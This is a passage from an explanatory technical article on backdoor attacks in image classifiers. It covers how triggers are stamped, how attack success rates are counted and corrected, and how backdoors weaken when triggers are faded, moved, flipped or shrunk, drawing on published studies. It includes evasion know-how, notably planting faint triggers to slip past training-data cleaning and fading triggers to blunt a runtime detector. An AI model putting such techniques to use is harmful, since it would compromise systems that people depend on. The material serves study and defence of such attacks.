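# How backdoor attacks weaken when the trigger is partial, faded or transformed

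## Backdoors, triggers and how attack success is measured

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour, learned in training, that a particular input pattern, called the trigger, switches on. The network works normally until the trigger appears, then gives an output that the attacker chose beforehand, called the target class. Researchers usually test a backdoor with the exact pattern the attacker used in training, but in use the pattern may arrive altered, for example when a camera photographs a sticker from further away, a website compresses an upload, or somebody misspells a word. Whether the backdoor still responds, and how quickly its response weakens as the alteration grows, depends partly on how successes are counted, because researchers use several conventions that give different numbers for the same model.

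*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early and much-copied example. A customer wants a classifier for road signs and pays someone else to train it. The trainer adds a yellow Post-it note to the sign in some of the stop-sign photographs and changes the label on those photographs from "stop" to "speed limit". Training then runs as usual, adjusting the network's weights to reduce its errors on both clean and altered photographs.

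That is enough to plant the backdoor. Stop signs with and without the note are otherwise almost identical but have different labels, so the network can fit both only if its weights respond to the yellow square. After training, the network still classifies clean stop signs correctly, so a customer who tests it on photographs without the note will find nothing wrong.

Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks side by side, one that classifies the sign and one that detects the trigger, with a final layer that lets the detector override the classifier. The attacker cannot add a second network because the customer has specified the architecture, so the poisoned training has to build the detector into the classifier's own weights. An attacker does not need to run the training, however. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*,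 studied an attacker who only adds some images to the training set and knows neither the model nor the rest of the data.

### Putting a trigger on an image

Stickers and faint overlays look like different techniques, but one line of arithmetic covers both. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, write the stamping step in this form:

x′ = (1 − a)x + a t

Here x is the clean image, t is the trigger on a canvas of the same size, and x′ is the resulting image. The opacity, a, is the weight of the trigger in the mixture, from 0 (absent) to 1 (opaque). It is an array with a value for each pixel, and the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Suppose a pixel has brightness 200 in the clean image and 40 in the trigger, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The result is 40 if a = 1, since only the trigger shows, and 200 if a = 0, since only the clean image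 does. If a = 0.25, the result is 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 40 = 160, a slight darkening that a person might well miss.

Different settings of the array give the different triggers:

- For an opaque patch, a is 1 inside a small square and 0 everywhere else. This is the Post-it note, and the usual name for it is a patch trigger.
- For a blended trigger, a has the same low value at every pixel, so that a whole second picture lies faintly over the first. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a field of random noise.
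- For a partly hidden patch, a is 1 on the part of the square that still shows and 0 on the part that does not.

A faded patch is an intermediate case, with a = 0.5 inside the square and 0 outside. Chen and colleagues also used glasses as a trigger, setting a to 1 on the pixels of the glasses and 0 on the rest of the face. In one variant, they lowered this value from 1 to 0.2 in the training images to make the glasses hard to notice.

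The formula slightly simplifies what happens when part of the note is hidden. Where a is 0, the original photograph shows through, as if that part of the note had torn off. A leaf lying across the note would instead cover both the note and the sign beneath it, and the leaf itself may affect the classification.

### Attack success rate and the success curve

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. A success curve plots the ASR against trigger strength as the trigger is made weaker or less complete. The curve has a maximum, usually at or near full strength, and a floor, which is the ASR when the trigger has no effect. The half-success point is the strength at which the ASR is midway between the maximum and the floor.

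Researchers count successful attacks differently. Li and colleagues leave out test images that already belong to the target class, since a photograph of a speed-limit sign can't show whether an attack makes the network mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. Chen and colleagues, who studied face recognition for uses such as security doors, accepted a prediction only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85, and treated anything less as "not sure". This threshold can lower an ASR but never raise it. If weak triggers tend to produce low-confidence predictions, the threshold will affect them most, and the same network could appear less tolerant of fading than it would under a plain count.

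### Two triggers, and two kinds of experiment

"Varying the trigger" can cause more serious confusion because it can mean changing either of two patterns. The planted trigger is the pattern in the poisoned training data, and the inference trigger is the pattern in the input given to the finished model. An experimenter can change the inference trigger and keep the same network, but must train a new network to change the planted trigger.

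Combinations of training and inference trigger opacity can be laid out in a grid. Each row is a network trained with a planted trigger of one opacity, and each column is an inference trigger of one opacity. Along a row, the network stays fixed and only its input changes, which gives a success curve in the sense needed here. The network changes from cell to cell down a column, where the inference trigger is fixed, and along the diagonal, where the planted and inference triggers match. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports whole grids for several attacks, which is unusual.

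Li and colleagues observed in 2020 that most existing attacks used the same trigger, in the same place, for training and testing. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) still described reusing the exact trigger as the common way to evaluate a backdoor. It also described attacks that use varied triggers but already include that variety in training.

Even very large experiments can omit tests of how a backdoored model responds to altered versions of its training trigger. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, report training 11,120 backdoored models to study which planted triggers make effective backdoors. They compared square patches of three sizes, five positions and three colours, along with two other attacks. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) instead keeps the test trigger fixed, in one case a corner patch of 2×2 pixels, and varies the strength of the trigger in the training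 data.

Both designs help an attacker decide which trigger to plant, but neither shows how an existing backdoor responds to a damaged trigger. If a network trained on a small patch has a low ASR on that same patch, it may never have learned the backdoor. A network trained on a larger patch might or might not respond to the small one, and only a direct test can show which. Similarly, a high ASR with a faint planted trigger shows that a network can learn from a faint pattern, but not that a network trained on a bold pattern will still respond when that pattern is faded.

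Feng and colleagues define a "trigger generalization gap" as the ASR with the planted trigger minus the average ASR over a family of inference triggers that never appeared in training. They set the gap to zero if the new triggers have a higher average ASR. The gap is a useful summary of how much an attack loses, but a single average cannot show where along the curve the loss occurs.

### The floor, and how to correct for it

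An ASR often stays above zero when the trigger disappears. Lin and colleagues report a grid of ASRs for a small white square on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The lowest value in the grid is 9.8%, which appears even in the cell where the trigger's opacity is 0 in both the training and test images, meaning that no image contains a trigger.

The explanation lies in which images are counted. Lin and colleagues measure ASR on test sets in which every image carries the trigger. MNIST has 10,000 test images, of which 980 are zeros. If zero is the target class and the zeros are counted, a network that reads the digits correctly will put 980 images in the target class, giving an ASR of 9.8% even though the trigger has no effect. The match is strong evidence that images of the target class are counted, but it does not quite settle which digit is the target, because the test set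 also has 982 fours, which round to the same percentage.

Lin and colleagues describe a similar floor, of about 10% on CIFAR-10, as a random guess. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes of equal size, so a random guess and the share of one class are both 10%. Results on that dataset therefore can't distinguish the two explanations, but results on their other datasets can. In CelebA, which they sorted into eight classes of faces, random guessing would give 12.5%, but with the weakest patch triggers the ASR settles near 28 to 30%. In GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, guessing would give about 2.3%, but some of the measured ASRs are close to 0.1%. Neither result fits guessing, but both fit a network that still classifies normally, with a target class that is common in CelebA and rare in GTSRB.

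The measured success rate of a failed attack therefore depends on the dataset, the target class and the method of counting. Abad and colleagues, who also count over a fully triggered test set, report success rates for failed attacks of around 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but around 0% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The 10% rates are not evidence that those attacks had a slight effect.

Correcting for this takes one step. Call the reported rate R and the floor f, both as fractions. A share f of the inputs would have gone to the target class anyway, and only the remaining 1 − f can show whether the trigger works. The corrected rate is therefore

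(R − f) / (1 − f)

On MNIST, where the floor f is 0.098, a reported 50% becomes 44.6% and a reported 20% becomes 11.3%. A reported rate equal to the floor becomes zero, and 100% stays 100%. With a floor of 28%, as in the CelebA case, a reported 50% becomes 30.6%. The calculation assumes that images the model already assigns to the target class without the trigger stay in that class when the trigger is added. That is usually close to true, but a patch that covers part of a digit can cause the model to misclassify an image it would otherwise get right.

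The correction rescales the ASR linearly, so the half-success point stays at the same opacity. On MNIST with a maximum ASR of 100%, that point is a reported ASR of 54.9% and a corrected ASR of 50%. The correction does change the opacity at which the ASR drops below a fixed cut-off, such as 50%. When a study excludes the target class from the start, as Li and colleagues and Feng and colleagues do, the floor is already close to zero and needs little correction. It may not be exactly zero, because an imperfect classifier will misclassify a few other images as the target class.

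### Kinds of alteration, and the shape of a curve

An image trigger can fade, move, change size, be mirrored or be partly hidden behind an obstacle. A text trigger can lose a word or gain a typing error. In the stamping formula, fading or hiding the trigger changes a, while moving it shifts a and t together. Flipping or resizing a whole photograph acts on x′, after the stamping, so it alters the rest of the picture along with the trigger.

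Any of these alterations might weaken a backdoor gradually or sharply. In a gradual decline, each further step of fading lowers the ASR by a similar amount until it reaches the floor. In a sharp one, the ASR stays near its maximum over much of the range, then drops to the floor within a narrow band around the half-success point. One measure of sharpness is the distance along the horizontal axis over which the ASR falls from 90% to 10% of its height above the floor. This distance is 0.8 for a straight line from opacity 1 to opacity 0, while a distance of 0.1 indicates a nearly abrupt drop.

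At a given trigger strength, the network either assigns an image the target class or does not. The curve of attack success against trigger strength averages these outcomes over thousands of images, so a gradual slope means that images switch to the target class at very different strengths, not that a weaker trigger partly works on each image. The slope is steep when most images switch at nearly the same strength. How much the switching strength varies between images depends a good deal on how the network was trained.

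The shape of the curve also depends on how trigger size is measured, because a square patch at half its width has only a quarter of its area. A test at only three strengths, such as full, half and none, can show that a backdoor weakens somewhere in between, but not whether it weakens gradually or all at once.

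## Fading the trigger: opacity, brightness and signal strength

Lin and colleagues made the fullest measurements of faded triggers, giving every trigger an adjustable strength and testing the whole range. They made 13 configurations from seven published attacks by changing the trigger image or filter. One varies the opacity of a square patch, and three vary the width of a small picture used as a patch. The other nine change the whole image. Two blend in the Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, one adds faint stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave, and one shifts pixels short distances to warp the image. Another compresses the image as a JPEG, another reduces its number of colours, and the last three apply the photo filters Gotham, Kelvin and Lomo. The filters have no strength setting, so Lin and colleagues mixed the filtered image with the original in proportions from 10% to 100%.

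For each configuration, they trained one network per trigger strength and tested each network at every strength. There were usually nine strengths, which gives a grid of 81 success rates. They did this on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA, though the published grids for colour reduction and the filters leave out MNIST. The trigger appeared in 5% of the training images, or 10% for CelebA. They used a simple network for MNIST and ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with about 11 million weights, for the other datasets.

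### A square patch at lower opacity

The table gives ASRs, in per cent, for three networks from the CIFAR-10 grid for the square patch. Each column shows one network, and the inference trigger becomes more opaque from top to bottom.

| Inference opacity | Planted at 1.0 | Planted at 0.7 | Planted at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.90 | 10.56 | 42.71 |
| 0.3 | 10.25 | 20.78 | 92.35 |
| 0.4 | 15.68 | 82.41 | 99.27 |
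| 0.5 | 46.49 | 98.66 | 99.88 |
| 0.6 | 84.39 | 99.84 | 99.99 |
| 0.7 | 97.01 | 99.98 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 99.53 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 99.91 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 99.98 | 100 | 100 |

The network trained on an opaque patch still assigns 97% of images to the target class when the patch's opacity is reduced to 0.7. Most of the drop in attack success rate comes over the next three steps, and by an opacity of 0.3 the rate is back at its floor of about 10%.

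Midway between this network's floor (9.90%) and its maximum (99.98%) is an ASR of 54.94%. The nearest measurements are 46.49% at opacity 0.5 and 84.39% at 0.6. If the curve runs straight between them, the half-success point is at an opacity of

0.5 + 0.1 × (54.94 − 46.49) / (84.39 − 46.49) ≈ 0.52

The same calculation gives 0.36 for the patch planted at 0.7 and 0.23 for the patch planted at 0.5. The floor for the 0.5 patch comes from an extra measurement at opacity 0.1, where the ASR is 10.39%. For every planted opacity from 0.3 to 1.0, the half-success point is about half the planted value, ranging from 45% to 54%.

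The opacity below which a patch stops working depends on the opacity of the planted patch. A trigger with opacity 0.4 at inference succeeds on 16% of images if the planted patch was opaque, 82% if its opacity was 0.7, and 99% if its opacity was 0.5.

The ASR falls fairly steeply but not abruptly. For the patch planted at opacity 1.0, it drops from 90% to 10% of its height above the floor over an opacity range of 0.24, whereas a linear decline would take 0.8. Opacity steps of 0.1 are coarse for measuring this range, but Lin and colleagues also report an MNIST grid with steps of 0.05. In that grid, a network trained on an opaque 3×3 patch has an ASR of 12.0% at opacity 0.3, 37.2% at 0.4, 76.8% at 0.5 and 93.5% at 0.6. The drop from 90% to 10% again spans about 0.24.

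Differences in contrast between the patch and the background might explain part of this slope, but they do not seem to be the main reason images switch at different opacities. The stamping formula changes each pixel by a(t − x), so a white patch alters a dark corner far more than a bright one, and should still work at lower opacity on images with dark corners. MNIST digits almost always have black corners, so a white patch there changes nearly every image by the same amount, yet the curve is about as gradual as on colour photographs. This comparison is rough because the MNIST network is different and smaller.

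The half-success point for an opaque planted patch is 0.46 on GTSRB, 0.55 on CelebA and 0.58 on MNIST. The reported ASR on CelebA at half opacity is 42.34%, or only about 18% after correcting for the floor of about 30%.

Some of this variation is probably noise. On the finer MNIST grid, the half-success point is 0.44 instead of 0.58. Lin and colleagues also report two CIFAR-10 grids for what appears to be the same setting, with the trigger in 10% of the training images. At half opacity, the network trained on an opaque patch has an ASR of 51% in one grid and 76% in the other. The half-success points are much closer, at 0.51 and 0.46, because ASR changes steeply with opacity in this range. A difference of a few hundredths between two triggers' half-success points therefore means little when each curve comes from a single network.

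### Blends, stripes, filters and warps

A blended trigger is already faint when the attacker plants it. For the Hello Kitty picture planted at an opacity of 0.3 on CIFAR-10, the ASR is 99.89% at 0.3, 95.46% at 0.25, 56.20% at 0.2 and 14.42% at 0.15. This looks like a much sharper drop than the patch has, since the backdoor goes from almost perfect to almost useless within 0.1. However, 0.1 is a third of the planted opacity. Dividing by the planted strength puts the triggers on a common scale:

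| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | Planted strength | Half-success point | Half-success point as a share of planted strength | Distance from 90% to 10% as a share of planted strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch (opacity) | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Hello Kitty blend (opacity) | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Noise blend (opacity) | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Sine-wave stripes (amplitude) | 20 | 13.5 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
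| Gotham filter (share of filtered image) | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Warp (distortion setting) | 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

These figures are linear interpolations between values in Lin and colleagues' grids. The warp still has an ASR of 15% at the weakest setting they tested, so its row uses an assumed floor of 10%.

On this scale, the ASR of the Hello Kitty blend falls slightly more gradually than that of the patch, but it starts falling sooner. Half the attacks fail once the patch has lost nearly half its planted opacity, or once the blend has lost a third. The Gotham filter is more fragile and fails on half the images once a fifth of it is removed. For the stripes, whose amplitude is the height of the sine wave in units of pixel brightness, the ASR falls from 96.52% at an amplitude of 20 to 82.40% at 16, 38.73% at 12 and 12.54% at 8.

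The half-success point depends about as much on the dataset as on the type of trigger, so the table is not a reliable ranking of trigger types. The same Hello Kitty blend reaches half success at 46% of its planted opacity on GTSRB, compared with 66% in the table, and the stripes reach it at 52% on CelebA, compared with 67%.

The shape of the curve also depends on the units used to measure trigger strength. For a network trained on images compressed at JPEG quality 10, the harshest setting in the experiment, the ASR falls from 93% at quality 10 to 52% at quality 40, 32% at quality 60 and 11% at quality 90. This is one of the straightest curves in the study. For a network trained on the strongest colour reduction, a single step down the scale cuts the ASR from 99.99% to 24.10%. Equal steps in JPEG quality or colour depth need not change the image by equal amounts. Opacity and amplitude are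 easier to interpret because doubling either of them doubles the change to each pixel, except where a pixel is already as bright or dark as it can be.

Warping behaves differently because a stronger warp moves each pixel further instead of adding more of the same pattern. When the planted warp is strong, the ASR still climbs steadily with the distortion. When it is weak, the ASR on CelebA rises and falls. The network trained at a distortion of 0.4 has an ASR of 98.89% at 0.6, 44.39% at 1.0, 85.42% at 1.6 and 64.03% at 2.0. After correction for CelebA's high floor, the ASR at 1.0 is only about 20%, so the trigger mostly fails at two and a half times its planted strength but mostly works again at 1.6.

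Lin and colleagues extended the range to a distortion of 5 and found the same rise and fall on top of a general upward trend. They attribute the rise and fall to periodic terms in the warp, such as angles, but did not test this by removing those terms. More distortion may therefore not always make this kind of image trigger stronger.

### Why stronger triggers usually work and weaker ones fail

In the patch table, a network trained on a half-opaque patch responds to the opaque patch on 100% of images, while a network trained on the opaque patch responds to the half-opaque one on 46%. The planted and inference triggers differ by the same amount in both cases, but in opposite directions.

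Attackers made use of this from early on. Chen and colleagues set the blend ratio separately for training and testing, because people are less likely to notice a faint pattern in the training data, and a stronger one works better at test time. In their face-recognition experiments, they added 115 training images with the Hello Kitty picture at an opacity of 0.02. The ASR was 37% when the picture appeared at 0.1 and 83% at 0.2, ten times its planted opacity. When they planted purple sunglasses at 0.2 and tested them fully opaque, 57 poisoned images were enough for an ASR above 90% with the medium and large sizes.

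Their results include much less evidence on triggers weaker than the planted one. Every Hello Kitty test used a higher opacity than the training images did. Only the random-noise pattern, planted at 0.2, was also tested at a lower opacity, 0.1. With 1,154 poisoned images, the ASR was 100% at 0.5 and 93% at the planted 0.2, but fell to 14% at 0.1. Their confidence threshold may have lowered the figure at 0.1.

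Li and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in brightness. Their trigger was an opaque 3×3 patch of black and grey pixels, with the grey at a value of 128. In the test images they changed that grey to other values between 0 and 255. The ASR fell sharply as the grey got darker but held steady as it got lighter. Darkening, like fading, reduces the contrast between the light and dark parts of the patch, but the patch stays opaque and at a value of 0 becomes a plain black square. Li and colleagues did not generalise from this one test, because a patch's appearance can change in many ways.

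The asymmetry also appears when the attacker controls only a small part of the training. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. Shokri Kalisa (2023), in *Unmasking the Power of Trigger Intensity in Federated Learning*, placed one malicious participant among 1,000 to 3,000 and used sine-wave stripes as the trigger. When the stripes had an amplitude of 100 in training and 60 in testing, the ASR was about 95% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and about 40% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. When the test amplitude fell to 20 or 10, the backdoor failed on both datasets. Networks trained at 10 and tested at 100 reached an ASR of about 100% on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, but on CIFAR-100, training at 10 failed to implant the backdoor.

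Most of this would follow from a simple threshold rule, in which the backdoor reduces the patch to a single number that grows with opacity and the network outputs the target class once that number passes a threshold. The training set contains only images with no trigger and images with the trigger at its planted opacity, so the threshold must lie between the values for those two cases. An inference trigger stronger than the planted one is further above the threshold, so it works. A weaker one falls in the gap, which the training data did not cover, and works only if the threshold is low enough. The rule also explains why the curve moves when the planted opacity changes, and why adding fainter triggers to the training data can make a backdoor more tolerant of fading. It does not explain why the threshold for a patch ends up near the middle of the gap.

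Activations inside the network give some evidence that the backdoor responds to a quantity that rises with trigger strength. Lin and colleagues used an existing method to find the neurons most involved in the backdoor, then recorded their activations on clean and triggered images. They compared a network trained on a patch of opacity 0.4 with one trained on an opaque patch. In both networks, the activations on triggered images moved further from those on clean images as the trigger shown at inference became more opaque. At a given inference opacity, clean and triggered activations were harder to tell apart in the network trained on the opaque patch. The result held when they replaced the usual unbounded activation function with one that levels off. The evidence is limited because the neurons were chosen for their link to the backdoor, which makes some such relationship unsurprising, and because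 the comparison covers only two training opacities.

The exceptions, where a stronger trigger works less well, occur mostly when the inference trigger is several times stronger than a very faint planted one. After EfficientNet, a compact image classifier, was trained on a patch of opacity 0.2, the ASR was 100% at opacity 0.4 but only 62% with an opaque patch. With the Lomo filter planted at 20% strength on CelebA, the ASR was 99.96% at 40% strength and 41.63% at full strength, not far above the floor. A full-strength filter changes much else about the photograph, so its strength alone is presumably too simple a description of the change. A patch larger than the planted one can also fail, because its image is partly different.

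Attackers can hide poisoned training data by using a faint trigger during training and a bolder one during the attack. When Lin and colleagues trained a network with a square patch at 0.4 opacity instead of 0.9, the share of poisoned images caught by Spectral Signature, a method for cleaning training sets, fell from 98.6% to 12.8%. The opaque patch still had an attack success rate of 96.5% on the resulting network.

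Presenting a slightly faded trigger hides the attack at the other end, when the finished model is in use. Scale-Up is a detector that multiplies an input's pixel values and raises an alarm if the predicted class stays suspiciously constant. Lin and colleagues measured it with a score on which 1 means perfect separation of triggered from clean inputs and 0.5 means guessing. For a network trained on an opaque patch, fading the inference trigger to 0.7 lowered the score from 0.96 to 0.62, while the ASR went only from 99.65% to 91.62%. The detector lost most of its power on the flat shoulder of the success curve, before the backdoor lost much of its own. (The main grid has 97.01% for that same combination of opacities, another sign of how much separate runs differ.)

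### Triggers too faint to be learned

The threshold picture applies only if the network learned the backdoor. In the CIFAR-10 grid, lowering the opacity of the planted patch from 0.3 to 0.2 almost eliminated the backdoor. A network trained with the patch at opacity 0.3 has an ASR of 98.72% at that same opacity. A network trained with it at 0.2 has an ASR of 13.29% at 0.2, 16.88% at 0.3, and no more than 25.89% even when the patch is opaque.

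This failure differs from the one in the patch table, where the network has learned the backdoor but the inference trigger is too faint to activate it. Raising the inference opacity distinguishes the two failures. Going from 0.3 to 1.0 increases the ASR from 10% to nearly 100% for the network trained on an opaque patch, but no available opacity helps much for the network trained at 0.2.

A network trained on CIFAR-10 with stripes of amplitude 8 as the trigger has an ASR of 31% on those stripes, which would count as a failed attack by most standards. The same network has an ASR of 77% on stripes of amplitude 20. It had partly learned the trigger, and testing it only at amplitude 8 would have missed most of that.

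The minimum opacity at which a trigger works depends on the dataset. The patch of opacity 0.2 that failed on CIFAR-10 succeeded on at least 98% of images in MNIST, GTSRB and CelebA. In the finer MNIST grid, the change comes at lower opacities. A network trained at 0.10 reaches an ASR of only 35.5% on an opaque patch, whereas one trained at 0.15 reaches 83.5% at the opacity it was trained on. The minimum also depends on the trigger's pattern. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on the Hello Kitty picture at 0.07 has an ASR of 78.77% on that trigger, compared with 12.60% for the noise pattern. Networks learned the noise pattern only at opacities of about 0.1 and above.

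This limit depends on how much of the training data is poisoned. When Lin and colleagues put the patch of opacity 0.2 into 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images instead of 5%, the ASR rose from 13% to 71% on that same faded patch and rose to 97% on the opaque patch. A patch of opacity 0.1 remained too faint at either rate. An opacity that fails in one experiment might therefore work in another with more poisoned images.

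Studies that weaken the trigger in both training and test images cannot separate a network's failure to learn the trigger from a trained backdoor's failure to respond to it. In *A4O*, Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025) divided the strength of a warp, a blend and a sharpening filter by successively larger whole numbers and found that the ASR fell slightly at first and then severely. Their formula applies the reduced strength to both training and test images, so the severe drop may show where networks stopped learning the trigger, not how much fading a trained backdoor can tolerate.

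A trigger that the network never learned can also change the baseline ASR. On CIFAR-10, the noise pattern planted at 0.01 has an ASR of 11.02% when it appears at 0.01 and 5.44% at 0.3. The visible noise seems to disturb the network as it would any classifier, making it less likely to choose the target class.

### Other networks and a larger transformer

Nearly all of these curves come from ResNet-18. To test whether the curves depend on the network, Lin and colleagues repeated the square-patch experiment on seven others, placing the trigger in 10% of the training images. Four were convolutional networks like ResNet-18, which process an image in small overlapping regions. The other three were vision transformers, which divide the image into pieces and compare them.

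For six of the seven models, the curve for an opaque planted patch has the familiar shape. The half-success point lies between opacity 0.43 and 0.54, and at opacity 0.2 the ASR is at its floor of 10 to 11%. Two of those six models are transformers (CvT and T2T-ViT), so changing the architecture does not by itself make much difference.

The seventh, SimpleViT, tolerates fading far better. After training on an opaque patch, it has an ASR of 99.57% at opacity 0.5, 92.59% at 0.3 and 70.24% at 0.2. Its half-success point must therefore lie below 0.2, the lowest opacity tested. Lin and colleagues attribute this to SimpleViT being significantly larger than the other networks. That may be right, but the evidence comes from one network, and no experiment in the study varies a network's size while keeping its design fixed. If size is the reason, the rule that a patch fails at about half its planted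 opacity would underestimate how much fading a backdoor in a larger model can withstand.

The task can also change how the ASR falls as the trigger fades. Lin and colleagues planted the Hello Kitty blend in YOLOv5, a network that finds and labels objects in a scene. They planted the picture at 0.3 opacity, and the ASR was 94% when tested at 0.3, 74% at 0.2, 50% at 0.15 and 24% at 0.1. The ResNet-18 classifier's ASR had already dropped to 14% at 0.15, so the object detector loses its backdoor at lower opacities and over a wider range of them.

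## Moving, resizing and flipping the trigger, on screen and through a camera

Moving a trigger patch by a few pixels can defeat a backdoor that would survive a good deal of fading, even though the patch keeps its exact pattern and full contrast. The outcome depends mostly on whether the training images showed the trigger in one place and at one size, or in many places and sizes. This difference in training also explains much of why some backdoors work through a camera and others do not.

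### Small shifts, flips and shrinking

Li and colleagues moved the trigger only at inference, leaving the trained network unchanged. They trained two convolutional networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10 with the black-and-grey 3×3 patch from their brightness test stamped in the same corner of a quarter of the training images. In the test images, the patch had an ASR of 100% in its original corner and below 50% when moved two or three pixels, which is less than a tenth of the 32-pixel image width.

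The shift is large relative to the patch. A 3×3 patch moved two pixels sideways covers only three of its original nine pixels, and one moved three pixels covers none of them. A bigger patch might still work after a longer move, but the experiment used only this size.

In practice, a trigger rarely moves separately from the rest of the image. A user may mirror or resize a whole image before classifying it, and Li and colleagues proposed doing so deliberately as a defence. They flipped each test image from left to right, or shrank it by a few pixels and placed it at a random position on a black canvas of the original size. For these tests they replaced the grey in the patch with white and added two more triggers, the same patch at opacity 0.2 and a different pattern, symmetrical from left to right, at opacity 0.25. The table gives ASRs in per cent, with VGG-19 first and ResNet-34 second.

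| Trigger | Unaltered | Flipped | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque patch | 100 / 100 | 1.1 / 0.8 | 22.7 / 14.9 | 1.6 / 1.5 |
| Faint patch | 100 / 100 | 0.9 / 0.8 | 40.8 / 18.2 | 1.8 / 1.8 |
| Symmetrical pattern | 95.6 / 98.7 | 95.7 / 98.8 | 67.1 / 24.2 | 3.7 / 4.8 |

Flipping the image moves the patch to the opposite corner and mirrors its pattern, which almost eliminates the backdoor. The symmetrical trigger looks the same after a flip and stays just as effective. The rest of the photograph is mirrored in both cases, so the attack must fail because the trigger changes.

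Shrinking the image shifts the patch by a distance that depends on where the smaller image lands. With four pixels of shrinkage, there are 25 possible positions, and only one puts the patch back in its corner. If all 25 were equally likely and only the patch's position mattered, the ASR would be at least 4%. The measured ASR is about 1.5%, so the shift cannot be the only cause of the drop. Shrinking also reduces the patch's width from 3 pixels to about 2.6 and blends its black and white pixels, which presumably lowers the ASR further.

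These transformations reduce ordinary classification accuracy far less than they weaken the backdoor. Flipping lowers accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point, and shrinking by four pixels lowers it by 4.3 points for VGG-19 and 2.7 for ResNet-34.

Li and colleagues looked for the reason in saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the score of the predicted class. The most influential pixels are mainly in the patch when it is in its usual place, but mainly in the photographed object after the image shrinks by four pixels. The shifted patch therefore seems to have little influence, rather than just slightly less than the object.

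Triggers other than small patches can also be fragile. Another test used a universal adversarial perturbation, a pattern computed to disrupt a classifier on almost any image, as the trigger. Flipping cut its attack success rate from 100% to 3.6% for VGG-19 and 0.7% for ResNet-34, while shrinking by four pixels cut it to 12.4% and 6.2%, respectively.

### Why position matters to a convolutional network

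A network's output can depend on where the trigger patch is, even though a convolutional layer slides the same small filters across the whole image. A filter that responds to a patch in one corner will respond to the same patch anywhere, so the dependence on position comes from other parts of the network.

Some networks, such as the small one Lin and colleagues used for MNIST, have separate weights for each position. In that network, the last convolutional stage produces 32 maps of 7×7 values, and the next layer has a separate set of weights for each of the 1,568 values. Training can therefore give a strong response in the bottom corner more weight than the same response in the middle.

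This explanation does not apply to ResNet-34, which averages each of its final maps over all positions. However, convolutional layers usually add a border of zeros around their input, so a filter at the edge receives different values from one in the middle. Over several layers, a network can use this difference to detect a patch only when it is beside a border. A corner patch has borders on two sides, so the network can learn to rely on them.

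Networks also reduce the resolution of their maps in stages, typically by keeping one value from each 2×2 block. If the patch moves by one pixel, its pixels fall into different blocks and the next layer receives different values. If it moves by a whole number of blocks, the next layer receives the same values in a different position.

Measurements in *Trembling triggers* (Pasquini and Böhme, 2020) fit this account. The paper took a published face-recognition network with a backdoor and altered its trigger, a square pattern, before blending it into photographs. When the square was shifted, the ASR had local peaks at 0, 8, 16 and other multiples of 8 pixels, rather than falling steadily with distance.

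They suggested that JPEG compression might be responsible, since it divides an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels. Yet when they skipped the compression that normally followed stamping, the ASR changed by less than two percentage points at every shift. The original photographs were already JPEGs, so this test does not rule out compression. Halving the resolution three times inside the network would also produce a spacing of 8 pixels, but nobody has tested that explanation on this network.

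These features mean a backdoor can depend on position, but the training data determine whether it does. Li and colleagues used a standard technique for making classifiers tolerate small shifts, adding four pixels of padding around each training image and cutting out a random 32×32 window. They stamped the patch on afterwards, so the position of the objects varied slightly while the patch always covered the same pixels. Responding to the patch only in that corner fitted the training data as well as responding to it anywhere, so nothing in the training favoured the broader response.

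### Training on triggers that move

To make the backdoor more tolerant, Li and colleagues trained new networks on poisoned images that they flipped at random and shrank by up to four pixels. The opaque patch then had an ASR of 100% under every alteration in the table above, on both networks, and the faint patch had an ASR of at least 98.7%.

Random padding leaves black edges around the image. If only poisoned images had these edges, the network might learn to treat the edges themselves as a trigger, which could explain this result. To rule this out, Li and colleagues applied the same random flips and shrinking to the clean training images.

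The symmetrical trigger's ASR on images shrunk by four pixels also rose, from under 5% to 90.9% on VGG-19 and 98.7% on ResNet-34. But on unaltered images, its ASR fell from 95.6% to 86.0% on VGG-19. This attack used fewer poisoned images than the other two, and Li and colleagues think there were too few to teach the network so many versions of the trigger.

The networks had learned to find the patch only at about the sizes they saw in training. The ASR fell sharply when the test images shrank by more than four pixels. When the training images shrank by less than four pixels, the ASR was lower on test images that shrank by exactly four, and it approached zero as the training range narrowed.

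An attacker who can only add images to a training set has to stamp the trigger on them beforehand. If the victim then crops and flips the images at random, as many training programs do, the trigger moves with the rest of the image. Cropping will sometimes cut off a patch in a corner, but the network will still train on the surviving patches in several positions. The drop to below 50% after a shift of two or three pixels applies to a network trained without this variety, so it may overstate how fragile a backdoor is when planted through poisoned data alone.

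### Larger and smaller patches

In their patch-width grids, Lin and colleagues use small pictures of a bomb, a flower and a Pokémon character as patches. The patches are 2 to 10 pixels wide on most datasets and 8 to 24 on CelebA, whose images are 128 pixels wide.

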